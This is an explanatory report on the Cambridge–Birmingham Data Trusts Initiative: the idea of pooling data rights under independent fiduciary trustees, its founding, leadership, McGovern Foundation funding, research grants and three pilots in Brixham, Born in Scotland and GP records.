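# The Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge: founding, leadership, funding and lifespan

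## What a data trust is and how the Initiative began

The Data Trusts Initiative was a research and grant-making programme that the University of Cambridge ran with the University of Birmingham. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar at Birmingham, co-chaired it. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, funded it. The programme launched in October 2020, and new posts appeared on its website until at least October 2022.

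The Initiative aimed to find out whether data trusts could work in practice. A data trust is an arrangement in which people pool their data, or their legal rights over it, and independent trustees decide how it is used for those people's benefit. Lawyers have used trusts for centuries to manage land and money on behalf of others, and Lawrence and Delacroix wanted to do the same with data about people.

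### How a data trust would work

People in Europe and Britain already have the rights that a data trust would pool. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law in force since 2018 that Britain has kept in amended form, lets a person ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them (the right of access), ask it to delete that data (erasure), or ask for the data in a format that another company's computers can read (portability). Each right has exceptions, and few people use these rights. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) cites a study in which some large organisations reported that they had never received an access request, although the right was by then more than fifteen years old.

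In a data trust, many people would place these rights in the hands of one trustee. Under trust law, settlors put something into a trust, trustees manage it, and beneficiaries gain from it. With data trusts, the settlors and beneficiaries are largely the same people. Delacroix explained at a Cambridge seminar that data trusts "work by centralising rights, not the data itself" (Ward and Cohen, 2021, *Data governance for the 21st century*). A hospital or a supermarket could keep its records where they are while the trustee negotiated over who else might use them.

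Pooling gives the trustee bargaining power. Someone who dislikes a social media company's terms can only accept them or leave, and leaving may mean losing touch with friends. A trustee acting for a hundred thousand users can use portability to offer their data to companies that accept the trust's conditions, and can demand erasure from companies that break them. Delacroix and Lawrence imagined that users would name their trust when they joined a site, which would then handle their data on the terms the trust had negotiated.

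The trustee owes the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, which is a duty of undivided loyalty that a court can enforce. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of care in English law, which requires only reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A trustee may draw a fee but may not profit from the trust or let other interests compete with those of the beneficiaries. If the members complain, a court can replace the trustee, and the trustee bears the burden of proving that they acted loyally. The Data Trusts Initiative, in its *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act* (2021), identified this reversal of the burden of proof as a key safeguard of trust law.

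Researchers studying a particular cancer usually ask each patient for consent separately, often around the time of diagnosis. The wording differs between studies, so the data can be hard to combine even when patients would gladly have allowed it. Several thousand patients and relatives could instead join a data trust whose terms allow health professionals to use their records for research and forbid any sale to insurers. A university team would make one request to the trustee, who would check it against the terms and could agree after asking for tighter security. If the trustee turned out to own shares in a drug company that gained from the deal, the members could go to court, and the trustee would have to justify the decision. Threatening to have the data erased gives the trustee less leverage here than elsewhere, because under the GDPR researchers can refuse a deletion request that would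 seriously impair their study. The trustee therefore has to negotiate safeguards before the research begins.

### Two meanings of one phrase

Lawrence traced the idea to conversations about data ethics with the barrister Jonathan Price in February and March 2015. Lawrence set it out in a blog post, *Data trusts* (2016), on 29 May 2016, and The Guardian published a shorter version, *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016), on 3 June. Lawrence was responding to a deal in which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, shared up to 1.6 million patients' records with the AI company Google DeepMind. Lawrence accepted that combined records could improve the understanding of disease, but nobody in the deal acted for the patients, and the hospital did not even have to inform them. Lawrence called such arrangements "data feudalism" and found a better model in the land societies of Victorian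 Britain, whose members pooled their money to buy large estates and split them into freehold plots, because freehold land gave its owners the vote.

The 2016 version included little legal detail. In The Guardian, Lawrence described a data trust as "a mutual organisation formed to manage data on its members' behalf". The blog post suggested trust law as the obvious legal framework. In both texts, though, the only check on the trustees was the trust's founding constitution, and courts had no role.

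Meanwhile, a government-commissioned review of Britain's AI industry in 2017 used "data trust" in another sense, to mean standard terms under which organisations with data could share it with AI developers. In October 2018 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit that promotes wider access to data, defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". In *Defining a data trust*, the ODI said it had found several loose definitions in use and feared that people would waste effort talking at cross purposes. Its own definition was still broad. Both organisations and individuals could put data in, and the beneficiaries included the researchers and developers who got access to it.

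The ODI tried the idea out in three pilots between December 2018 and 31 March 2019, with money from two public bodies, the Office for AI and Innovate UK. All three dealt mainly with sharing between organisations:

- With the conservation network WILDLABS, the ODI looked at pooling video and sound recordings that might help to stop the illegal wildlife trade.
- With the non-profit WRAP, it looked at data on food waste, which manufacturers and retailers keep to themselves.
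- With the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority, it looked at data from parking sensors, electric-car charging points and a communal heating system in social housing.

Alex Blandford, who worked on the pilots, described them as "alphas", early versions for testing an idea. The Open Data Institute concluded that a data trust could help where the parties' interests conflict. In the wildlife pilot, the conflict was between academics collecting data and developers who wanted to build applications with it. But the pilots did not get much further than the alpha stage. When they closed, the wildlife partners were still looking for money to set up a trust, and the London work had produced recommendations for designing one.

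The project's lawyers also advised against using trust law, reasoning that a trust must hold property and that the law does not treat data as property. Pinsent Masons, one of the law firms involved, reported that the ODI had concluded that trust law was "inappropriate" for the purpose and that the next step was to look for suitable corporate structures.

### The 2019 paper and the Jesus College workshop

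Delacroix and Lawrence had circulated a draft of their own proposal in 2018 and published it in *International Data Privacy Law* in 2019. They disagreed with the ODI's lawyers about the law, but their larger disagreement was about what a data trust is for.

They argued first that consent was not enough protection. Someone who clicks "I agree" makes a single yes-or-no decision, usually without reading the terms, but the harm they worried about builds up slowly. No one fact that a company learns about a person matters much, but over years the facts add up to a profile that strangers use to judge that person, in many small decisions, hardly any of which are worth a legal challenge. They did not think that owning the data would help either, because few people have time to watch over such property, and data about one person is often data about others too. Lawrence explained in a later lecture,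 *AI and Data Trusts* (2022), that someone who shares their genome also shares information about their children's, and that someone who uploads an address book shows who knows them.

Another problem is the imbalance of power. A company with data from millions of people can afford experts to process it, but none of those people can afford experts to monitor the company. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed making such companies "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence thought this unworkable, because a company that has to maximize the value of personal data for its shareholders cannot also give undivided loyalty to the people the data describes. They compared it to a doctor who earns a commission on prescriptions. They had the same objection to an earlier proposal, made in 2004 by the lawyer Lilian Edwards, to treat data collectors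 as trustees. They therefore insisted that the trustee come from outside the company.

They also wanted many trusts, because people differ in how much risk they will accept and in what they want their data used for. One trust might give data freely to medical research while another sought the best financial return, and members could switch between them. They called their version "bottom-up" because the people the data describes would set up these trusts or choose among them. They wrote that such a market could exist only if new trusts were easy to create and the data was secure, portable and erasable.

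The main weakness of data trusts is recruitment, because a trust bargains well only once it has many members and so has little to offer the first few. Delacroix and Lawrence also worried that only people who already understood the risks would join, leaving everyone else worse protected than before. They considered enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, much as employers enrol staff in a pension, but urged great caution because this would be paternalist.

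Their answer to the legal question was that the trust would hold rights and need not hold data. Solicitors already keep clients' money on trust in bank accounts, and a bank account is only a right to payment from the bank. Ben McFarlane, a property lawyer at Oxford, supported this reasoning in *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019), a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog. He pointed out that data can be suitable for a trust even if it does not count as property for another legal purpose.

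That answers the property objection fairly well, but another remains. McFarlane called it "a big 'if'" whether people can assign their GDPR rights to a trustee at all. The GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit body to lodge complaints and go to court for them, but it has no such provision for access, erasure or portability. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence argued that new legislation would be needed to fill this gap, and that a data trust built on contracts or company law would face the same difficulty. By January 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative was taking a less strict view, saying that a data trust need not involve a transfer of rights and that members could keep the power to take theirs back.

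The two founders took the proposal to a workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 23 September 2019, which they organised with Julian Huppert and with support from Jessica Montgomery. McFarlane gave a keynote on the basics of trust law. The workshop note, the Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's *Data Trusts* (2019), states that a valid trust requires a subject matter, a trustee, and either identified beneficiaries or an exclusively charitable purpose. It also contains a warning about "trust-washing", the use of the term for systems that give the public no meaningful say and do nothing to help people assert their data rights together. The note summarises a discussion, not an agreed position, but the warning matches a passage in the founders' paper, where they discuss the government review's use of the term under a heading about "trust" as a marketing tool.

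Jack Hardinges, who led the ODI's work on data institutions, replied in early 2020. The ODI now defined a data trust as "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", which moved the duty of loyalty from its list of desirable features into the definition. It did not accept that only trust law could impose that duty, and Hardinges gave the example of the National Trust, which looks after historic land and began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company. He also objected that the workshop had tied a general tool to a single use, correcting the imbalance between companies and the people in their databases. The ODI worked mostly with companies and governments, and wanted a definition that covered the data they held.

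Each definition fits the cases its makers had in mind. A food manufacturer's waste figures are not about anybody, so a bottom-up trust would have no personal rights to pool. The Cambridge organisers accepted this. In their note, they recommend ordinary agreements between organisations for such data, and their example, a project on the illegal wildlife trade, looks very much like the ODI's own pilot. The case for the narrower definition is stronger where the data is personal, because a contract between two companies does not ordinarily appoint anyone to act in the interests of the people the data describes. Later usage partly followed the founders' definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) kept the term for arrangements under UK trust law and treated cooperatives and contracts as separate tools. The international partnership GPAI, however,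 combined the two camps' views of what a data trust is for. In its *Enabling data sharing for social benefit*, the aims include both wider data sharing and a fairer balance of power.

### The launch and the founding date

The Initiative's website predates its launch, and its two earliest posts are dated 6 February 2020. One covers the 2019 paper and the workshop. The other collects press comment and mentions Covid-19, a name the World Health Organization introduced only on 11 February, so someone must have revised the text later. More posts followed in March, June and early October, mostly on government policy towards data trusts in the EU, India and Canada.

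The University of Cambridge announced the programme on 21 October 2020. The programme was to include research on how trust law and fiduciary duties could help govern data, and pilot projects in which communities would build institutions for their own needs. Lawrence said the aim was to move the debate "from concept to real-world application". The first workshop under the new name took place on 26 November, and the Data Trusts Initiative (2020) used it to list the open research questions.

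October 2020 is a better start date for the Initiative as an organisation than early 2019. The University of Cambridge department's list of news about the programme starts with the October launch, and in a May 2022 lecture Lawrence summed up the Initiative's "first 18 months of operation", which puts its start at about November 2020. Rachel Gardner (2022), announcing two of the pilots for the department in March 2022, wrote of a project that had gone from theory to deployment in "three fast-paced years". That would put the start in early 2019, before the Jesus College workshop and well before the launch, but Gardner also described the Initiative's own investigations as the work of "the last year". The three years probably cover the founders' joint work on the idea, which for most of 2019 consisted of a paper and a workshop.

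## Who led the Initiative and who paid for it

The University of Cambridge organised the Initiative "in collaboration with the University of Birmingham", and Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology hosted it. Cambridge seems to have done most of the work of running it. Enquiries went to a Cambridge email address, the director and project manager worked in the department, and Cambridge checked the organisations that applied for pilot money. Delacroix was the only Birmingham academic in the launch notice, so Birmingham's contribution may have been little more than Delacroix's time.

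### Co-chairs and staff

Lawrence was the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, according to the University of Cambridge. The post is named after DeepMind, whose deal over hospital records had prompted Lawrence's first article on data trusts. The Initiative was part of Lawrence's wider programme on using machine learning effectively. According to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page by Lawrence's research group, ML@CL, the group sat on the data governance working group of GPAI, the international partnership on AI, and helped scope GPAI's own project on data trusts.

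Delacroix provided legal expertise. In March 2021 Delacroix contributed to a report on legal mechanisms published jointly by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the UK's AI Council, according to the University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts*. Delacroix also interviewed people for the Initiative's blog. A copy of the blog's index on checksite.ru lists conversations in 2021 with the property lawyer Ben McFarlane and Paul Nemitz of the European Commission, with Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, and with Mark Surman, executive director of Mozilla, which was running its own funding programme for data stewardship.

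The director was Jessica Montgomery, who came from science policy and had supported the 2019 workshop at Jesus College. According to *Jessica Montgomery*, MyData's speaker biography for a December 2020 conference, Montgomery had advised select committees as a senior clerk at the House of Commons, then set up and led a programme of policy work and public dialogue on AI at the Royal Society. Montgomery wrote papers on data governance with each of the co-chairs.

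While directing the Initiative, Montgomery was also executive director of the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, a Cambridge programme that applies AI to scientific research. The University of Cambridge also lists Montgomery as an adviser to ELISE, a European network of AI researchers, and a board member of Women in Machine Learning. The OECD's *Jessica Montgomery* profile adds that Montgomery co-led GPAI's data trusts project. Lawrence's group was involved too, so GPAI's work on data trusts was not independent of the Initiative, and GPAI's interest is weak evidence that the idea had persuaded outsiders. Montgomery later became director of ai@cam, the university's AI mission. The Bennett School's *Jessica Montgomery* biography from that period still lists the Initiative, which it describes as an "incubator programme", among the programmes Montgomery leads.

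The Initiative also had a project manager. The University of Cambridge still has a profile for the post, without a name and with a note that the person is no longer active in the department.

The title "co-chair" suggests a committee, and there is one trace of such a body. The University of Cambridge wrote in its terms for the research grants that a "project advisory board" would review the finished papers. No list of the board's members or reference to a steering committee could be found. It is unclear whether the board met regularly or was a few colleagues who had agreed to read drafts, and whether any member could overrule the co-chairs.

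### The McGovern Foundation's donation

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, named after the founder of the technology publisher IDG, funded the Initiative. US tax returns summarised in ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc* show that the foundation received $1.15 billion in contributions in the year to June 2017. Its charitable disbursements rose from $43.1 million in 2021 to $73.7 million in 2022.

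The university described the donation as support for "research and engagement activities" in technology, policy and law. The Initiative's *Developing a data trusts research agenda* (2021) says more specifically that the activities would clarify the concept of a data trust and explore ways of operating one. The donation also paid for the pilots. Gardner, announcing the first two in March 2022, thanked the foundation for "supplying the means to turn this idea into reality". Cambridge named no other donor, although the co-chairs' salaries presumably came from their universities.

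Vilas Dhar, the foundation's president, said at the launch that the way data is held and governed had to change if everyone was to share in the benefits of AI. Dhar expected the Initiative to lead towards institutions that "give individuals and communities the ability to protect and control their data". Like the founders in their case for data trusts, Dhar emphasised the people the data describes, but did not mention trust law.

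No public statement of the donation's size or intended duration could be found. Neither the launch notice nor the version published by Cambridge's fundraising office, *New Data Trusts Initiative will spearhead community-focused data governance*, gives an amount. Most entries in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's online list of grants state a purpose but no sum. One, for example, records only that the foundation supported "priority areas" at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

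The foundation's tax returns are the best place to look for the Cambridge donation. US private foundations must itemise their grants by recipient in an annual return, Form 990-PF, but ProPublica's summaries contain only yearly totals, which are little help in working out the size of a single grant. The foundation changed its accounting year in 2020, so the October launch falls in a short return for the second half of that year, in which it reported $20.2 million in charitable disbursements. The Cambridge donation could be in that return or, if the foundation paid in instalments, spread over several.

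The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation did publish the size of some other grants. *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI* includes $2 million for a United Nations project on access to data and $200,000 for a group of Californian newsrooms. These grants vary too widely to support a guess at the size of the one to Cambridge.

The foundation also gave a grant to the ODI, which was on the other side of the argument over what a data trust is, to help establish its data institutions programme. "Data institutions" was the ODI's term for organisations that look after data on behalf of others, usually for public, educational or charitable aims. The term covered cooperatives and data unions run by the people the data describes, as well as bodies that help companies share data with one another. The ODI planned to use the grant to find partners abroad, look for new sectors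 to test such institutions in, carry out small research projects and evaluate its own work. It did not publish the amount. For 2023, the ODI announced a further $1 million from the foundation, partly to continue this programme, and noted that its earlier work had included designing data trusts to tackle climate change. The foundation evidently supported the general idea of looking after data for other people and let those it funded decide on the legal form. Its later grants in this field included one to King's College London in 2024.

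### How the Initiative passed the money on

The Initiative funded outside teams through two open calls, one for research and one for pilot projects. The University of Cambridge announced the calls on 17 December 2020 and 28 July 2021.

| | Research grants | Pilot projects |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 29 January 2021 | 30 September 2021, for an expression of interest |
| Largest award | £15,000 | "£100-150,000", open to discussion |
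| Who could apply | Researchers in any discipline and any country | Individuals and organisations of any type, in any sector and any country |
| Selection | A panel judged the proposals | Expression of interest, shortlist, full application, due diligence by Cambridge |
| Time limit | Report within a year of starting | Spend the money or return it by 31 December 2022 |

The research call was small. Applicants had six weeks over Christmas to apply and had to be ready to start almost at once. The panel judged proposals on what they would add to the practical development of data trusts, how far they would help build a community of people working on the subject, and whether the team could deliver in time. Each team had to write a working paper for the Initiative's website and present at least interim findings at a workshop by September 2021. They could publish the final paper wherever they liked.

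Seven teams received grants, including university lawyers, a German think tank, a firm of architects, a technology company and a non-profit in Québec. At no more than £15,000 each, the grants totalled at most £105,000, which is less than the maximum available to a single pilot. The Initiative does not appear to have published the amount each team received.

One of the seven teams receiving the programme's money included Delacroix, a co-chair. With Jef Ausloos, Alexandra Giannopoulou and Heleen Janssen, who also had a Cambridge affiliation, Delacroix was to study whether the GDPR allows people to hand their data rights to a third party. The founders' whole proposal depended on this question. It made sense for Delacroix to work on it, and some overlap between funders and funded was hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. However, the university did not name the panel's members in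 the terms of the call or explain there how it would handle conflicts of interest, and no public account could be found of whether Delacroix stepped aside from the decision.

In the more demanding pilot call, the University of Cambridge wanted projects with the three main features of the founders' model: collective action, an independent trustee, and fiduciary duties backed by the courts.

Applicants first filled in a form, the University of Cambridge's *Pilot Funding Expression of Interest Questions* (2021). They had 300 words to describe their proposed trust and up to 500 on the obstacles they expected. They also had to identify the beneficiaries, estimate the cost and give details of their organisation for the due diligence checks. The last four questions were multiple choice and covered their progress with the law, the technology, finding members and involving those members in decisions.

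Despite the three required features, applicants could answer the question about law by saying that they were also considering a cooperative or a community interest company (a British form of company for social enterprises), or that they had looked at trust law and preferred something else. The university told them that there were no right or wrong answers, since the purpose was to find out what help they would need. The Initiative still insisted on fiduciary duties, but it was at least willing to talk to people who wanted to create them by means other than trust law, which brought it closer to Hardinges's position.

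The Initiative's own team read the expressions of interest and drew up the shortlist. They looked at how well each project fitted the three features, why the applicants wanted a data trust, and whether they were likely to pass Cambridge's due diligence. It is not documented who chose between the full applications or how many applicants there were.

Although the call was open to the whole world, both of the pilots that Gardner announced on 15 March 2022 went to British teams that already held research grants from the Initiative. Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led one, and the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick led the other. The Initiative had always meant the research to prepare the ground for pilots, and these teams had spent a year thinking about the problems that the application form asked about. Without the number of applicants, it is impossible to say whether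 they beat strong competition or whether few others applied.

The winning teams had about nine and a half months to spend the money, unless they began work before the announcement. The spending deadline was seventeen months after the call opened, and choosing the pilots took seven and a half of those months. In the time left, a team would have to hire people, consult the community, settle the legal form, find a trustee and persuade enough members to join. The grant could cover staff, training, events, travel and software, and the Initiative also offered advice and workshops.

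The deadline was an even bigger problem for the period after the award. The grant covered only costs incurred during the award period, so none of it could pay a trustee in 2023. A data trust is supposed to look after its members' interests for years, so each pilot would need other income almost as soon as it existed. Bell's pilot, for example, was to serve a study of pregnant women and their children. A woman who joined early in pregnancy on the day of the announcement would have had a baby only a few months old when the funding ended. The deadline may have reflected the term of the foundation's donation, but neither the foundation nor Cambridge has published that term.

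## What the Initiative did: research grants, policy advice and three pilots

The Initiative began by asking what a working data trust would need and by advising governments. It then paid seven teams to study the harder questions in 2021 and 2022, and from 2022 it funded three pilots. None of the pilots appears to have set up a legal trust.

### Working papers and policy advice

The Initiative held three workshops between November 2020 and June 2021 and wrote a working paper on each. The first paper, *Data trusts*, listed open questions. The Initiative wanted to know where data trusts fitted among other institutions, how to reconcile the wishes of individual members with those of the community, and what besides the courts should keep trustees honest. It also asked how to include people who know little about data, how a trust would cover its costs, and which real cases to try first. It later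 funded research on most of these questions, but none of the grants went to a project mainly about a trust's finances.

The second paper, also called *Data trusts*, compared the law in different countries. A trust can pool only the rights that its members have, and in January 2021 these varied widely. Europeans had rights under the GDPR, while Americans had few under federal law, although Californians could have their data deleted and refuse its sale. The legal forms varied too. In Delaware, the founders of a trust can write the trustees' duties, and the members can steer the trustees through a company they own. An Indian government committee had proposed "community data trustees" that could be government bodies, which is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's founders' insistence on independence. In Toronto, the developer Sidewalk Labs had proposed an "urban data trust" for data collected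 across a waterfront district. The Initiative considered this a misuse of the term because the plan did not address residents' concerns about surveillance and consent.

The comparison also exposed a difficulty with fiduciary duty, because a trustee loyal to each member would sometimes act differently from one loyal to the community. Suppose most members of a city's trust want to share their travel records with transport planners, but a few fear that the records will show where they worship. A duty of undivided loyalty to "the beneficiaries" does not settle whether the trustee should share the records, and the Initiative left designing a better duty to later work. It also told anyone starting a pilot to plan for failure. Trust law helps because a court can appoint a caretaker if a trustee fails.

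In the third paper, from June 2021, the Data Trusts Initiative introduced its seven research projects and listed trade-offs that any trust would face. Members should be able to leave easily, for example, but a trust becomes unstable if many leave at once. A professional trustee saves members effort but takes decisions away from them.

The Initiative also advised policymakers. In January 2021 it responded to a consultation on the EU's draft Data Governance Act, a law setting rules for data intermediaries. In March it was a partner, with the ODI and the City of London Law Society, in the report on legal mechanisms from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Council. In November it published a post on how the British government could support data trusts, while a government department was seeking views on data intermediaries.

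Lawrence and Montgomery also co-led GPAI's data trusts project, with Seongtak Oh of South Korea's National Information Society Agency. The project commissioned the ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, to survey people who were building data trusts or similar bodies or working on related topics, and 45 responded. According to GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), 82% agreed with its definition of a data trust, which includes independent trustees with fiduciary duties. This is weak evidence of a wider consensus, because there were few respondents and all of them already worked in the field.

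In practice, the projects used companies, foundations, non-profits and cooperatives, and they typically performed four or five of the six functions that GPAI expected of a data trust. Many pooled data and had safeguards against misuse, but the trustee's role proved hard to implement. This is a serious problem for the founders' model, because its independent trustee distinguishes it from an ordinary agreement to share data.

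### Seven research projects and two legal objections

The research grants covered law, health, cities and technology. The results below include posts on the Initiative's blog.

| Leader | Question | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aline Blankertz, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank | What can recent attempts to build data institutions teach? | A post in October 2021 on how to regulate data trusts |
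| Jessica Bell, University of Warwick | Can data trusts give people a greater say in health research? | The Born in Scotland pilot |
| Bilyana Petkova, University of Graz | How might a data trust work in a city? | A post in July 2022 on Italy as a testbed |
| Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, architects | How can a data trust serve a small coastal town? | The Brixham pilot |
| Jessica Leblanc, TIESS, a non-profit in Québec | How can a civil-law jurisdiction create data trusts? | A report in June 2022 with a model founding document |
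| Jef Ausloos, Sylvie Delacroix, Alexandra Giannopoulou and Heleen Janssen | Does the GDPR let people hand their rights to a third party? | A starting position in June 2021: the GDPR neither forbids nor expressly allows it |
| James Kingston, Dataswift, a technology company | What mix of law and technology gives people more control? | A plan for a prototype trust built on personal data accounts |

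Two of the projects dealt with objections that could have sunk the whole idea in much of Europe.

McFarlane objects that the GDPR may not let people hand their rights to a trustee. The draft Data Governance Act made this objection more pressing, because some readers feared that Recital 24 of its preamble would rule out such delegation. The Data Trusts Initiative answered that members need not transfer their rights. This reduces the legal problem but doesn't remove it, because the trustee must still be able to send an access or erasure request that a company has to obey. If the company can insist on hearing from each member separately, the members have to do the work themselves and the trustee loses much of its bargaining power.

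The four lawyers studying the question started from the fact that the GDPR does not specify whether a trustee can make access and erasure requests on people's behalf. A company that wanted to refuse such a request could argue that lawmakers expressly let non-profits bring complaints for people, and would have mentioned access and erasure too if they had meant to include them. The trustee could answer that people appoint others to act for them in all sorts of legal matters, and that nothing in the GDPR forbids it here. GPAI still listed the delegation of rights as an open legal question in late 2021. A pilot could have tested the point by sending a company requests on its members' behalf, but no record could be found of one doing so.

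The other objection is that many countries have no trust law. Trusts developed in the common law of England and the countries that inherited it, while most of continental Europe has civil law, which is based on written codes. In its January 2021 response to the EU, the Initiative wrote that the principles of trust law had equivalents elsewhere. By June it accepted that some civil-law countries had no equivalent of the duty of undivided loyalty and might need substitutes.

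Although Québec is a civil-law jurisdiction, it has trusts, which work differently from English ones. Leblanc (2022), in *Social Data Trusts*, explained that an English trustee owns the property for somebody else's benefit, whereas nobody owns the property in a Québec trust. The settlor moves it into a separate fund, which the trustees administer for a stated purpose. A "social trust" must serve some general interest, such as science or education, and cannot exist mainly to make a profit. It needs no beneficiaries, while English law generally allows a trust without beneficiaries only if it is charitable.

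Leblanc proposed to govern such a trust with three documents. The founding act would set out the trust's purpose, the trustees' powers and the rules for monitoring them. Because only a court can change this act, technical standards that will go out of date belong in a charter of principles and a management framework that the trustees can revise. Leblanc offered the result as a prototype to guide other projects, not as a model to copy.

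This answers the civil-law objection for Québec, but trustees there must act in the best interest of the trust's purpose, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence wanted them to serve the people the data describes. Leblanc also designed the prototype for non-profits that share data with each other, which is closer to the ODI's idea of a data trust than to the founders'. The problem of handing over rights also recurs, because in Québec control over personal information is part of the right to privacy, which nobody can transfer or give up by contract.

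The Québec solution is also hard to apply elsewhere, because a French or Austrian group cannot use Québec's civil code and would have to find something similar in its own law. Within the province, the work led to practical tools. TIESS's *The Social Utility Trust* (2023) offers a template deed for a data trust, which the founders must sign before a notary. The Initiative can take only part of the credit for this, since Leblanc named Québec's economy ministry as the main financial partner.

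### Brixham

The Initiative hoped to learn from the pilots what it could not learn from research. Gardner (2022) wrote that most of the remaining questions about data trusts could "only be resolved by trialling data trusts methods". The leaders of the first two pilots had both held research grants and were continuing the same work.

Nicholson and Charlick led the pilot in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon. They planned to begin by asking residents how local data might help with the environment, health, cutting carbon emissions and town design, rather than with a particular set of records. They would then support collective decisions about how the data was used. Nicholson hoped to build the community's "capacity to use and share data securely".

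In May 2022 the local group Prospect Brixham announced a year-long pilot "to establish a community data trust". The group's website does not mention the Initiative, but the town, date and aim match those of the Initiative's Brixham pilot, so the two are almost certainly the same project. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) invited residents to events, workshops and a data competition. It also included short articles on subjects such as heating costs and population density in Torbay, the district that includes Brixham.

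Articles like these could interest people in data, which would help a trust recruit members. But a population density figure describes a district, so it gives a trustee no personal rights to pool. To follow the founders' model, the Brixham pilot would have needed residents to entrust it with rights over data about themselves, such as their energy use or travel, and there is no sign that they did.

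It did produce an organisation, Prospect Brixham. Companies House's *Company Overview for PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC* lists it as a community interest company, not a trust, incorporated on 22 July 2022. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* that the directors of any non-charitable company owe their fiduciary duties to the company, even if it has social aims. Prospect Brixham could still become a trustee by accepting that role in a separate deed, but no such deed could be found.

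### Born in Scotland

Bell led the second pilot with Rebecca Reynolds of the University of Edinburgh and Ann Hagell of the Association for Young People's Health. They worked with Born in Scotland in the 2020s, a birth cohort study that follows children from before birth. The data was much more sensitive than in Brixham and included health, administrative and social records of pregnant women and their children.

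Studies of this kind usually ask a mother at the start for broad consent to future research. If she later dislikes some use of the data, she can withdraw. Her child has no say at first, although the study may hold the child's data for decades. Bell's team wanted to find out whether a trustee could give both mother and child a continuing say. According to the University of Warwick's *About the Project*, the team aimed to "build a pilot data trust" that could serve as a framework for others in health research.

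They mostly produced research and explanation. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* lists a blog post, an animation and an infographic on what a data trust is and how it might work in health research. In February 2025, long after the original spending deadline, the Born in Scotland team was still preparing to ask the study's participants for their views. Its *Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invited up to 15 of them to a focus group, where they would watch a three-minute video and discuss whether they would trust a data trust with their health data. The sheet described the data trust as "a new idea that would allow people" to place their data and rights with an independent organisation, so the study evidently did not have such an organisation yet.

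*Data Trusts for Health Research* (Bell, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk, lists the topics of the findings but not the results. The topics include participants' views on data governance, with a comparison between the Scottish study and an Australian one, Generation Victoria. Bell also planned to discuss how to make data trusteeship a profession and how to involve children in decisions. The organisers marked the talk as cancelled.

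### The General Practice Data Trust

The third pilot grew out of public opposition to a plan to collect medical records. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then managed national health data in England, announced that it would collect patients' records from general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. Planners and researchers would receive the records with direct identifiers replaced by codes. Patients who did not opt out would count as having agreed. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital put the scheme on hold.

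Sarah Devaney, a health lawyer at the University of Manchester, led a team that investigated why so many people had opted out and whether a data trust would change their minds. Some groups opt out more than others, so conclusions drawn from the remaining records could be wrong for the groups that opt out most. Devaney (2023) reported opt-out rates of 7% in London and 4% in the North East and Yorkshire, with people in their thirties the most likely to opt out.

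The team first had to find these people because there was no central list. It recruited patients through social media, the local press and its own contacts, and received 184 survey responses from patients and 86 from GPs. It then carried out 18 interviews: ten with patients, six with researchers, campaigners and other interested people, and only two with GPs or practice managers. GPs who had offered to talk were too busy.

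The team also ran two online focus groups with the Patients Association, a charity. It chose 24 of the 53 people who answered an appeal in the charity's newsletter, selecting for a mix of ages, ethnic backgrounds and regions. About half of the 24 had opted out or would have done so. Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control* reports 24 participants, but Redhead and colleagues counted 22, so two may have dropped out.

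Most participants were willing to share their records for research that helped the NHS, but they didn't trust the people running the scheme. Some had opted out only because nobody had told them enough about it. Many feared that private companies would profit from their data. They wanted to know who would use it and for what, and to have ongoing control rather than a single yes-or-no choice. They generally liked the idea of a trust and wanted patients among the trustees, although one worried about "a compliant board of trustees".

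At least ten of the focus group members worked in health and social care or had other ties to it, and the team acknowledged that their views might differ from those of patients generally. The study is good evidence of why some people opted out, but it cannot show how many of the million would share their records again if a trust existed.

The opt-out supports part of the founders' case, because a million people together stopped a national programme that one patient's refusal would not have changed. They did this without a trustee, but they could only refuse. A trustee acting for them could have offered NHS Digital their records on conditions, such as a ban on certain commercial uses.

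Redhead and colleagues proposed a design for a data trust, but wrote that the study "did not aim to establish a working data trust". They preferred a charitable incorporated organisation to a traditional legal trust because they thought a trust for GP records would need to sign contracts with researchers, which a charitable trust cannot do in its own name. A charitable incorporated organisation, a form introduced in 2013, can hold property and sign contracts like a company, but the people who run it have the duties of charity trustees. Patients could join as voting members, elect trustees and remove them in some circumstances. Committees including patients could decide who got access to the data, and drug companies could pay higher fees than universities.

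Their proposal differs from the founders' model in whom it serves. A charity must benefit the public, so its beneficiaries would include everyone with a stake in the NHS, whether or not they had contributed their records. This suits patients who want to help others, as many in the study did. But a trustee might have to choose between the wishes of a cautious contributor and research that could benefit millions. Redhead and colleagues partly addressed this by suggesting that the charity's stated purpose require "terms acceptable to patients".

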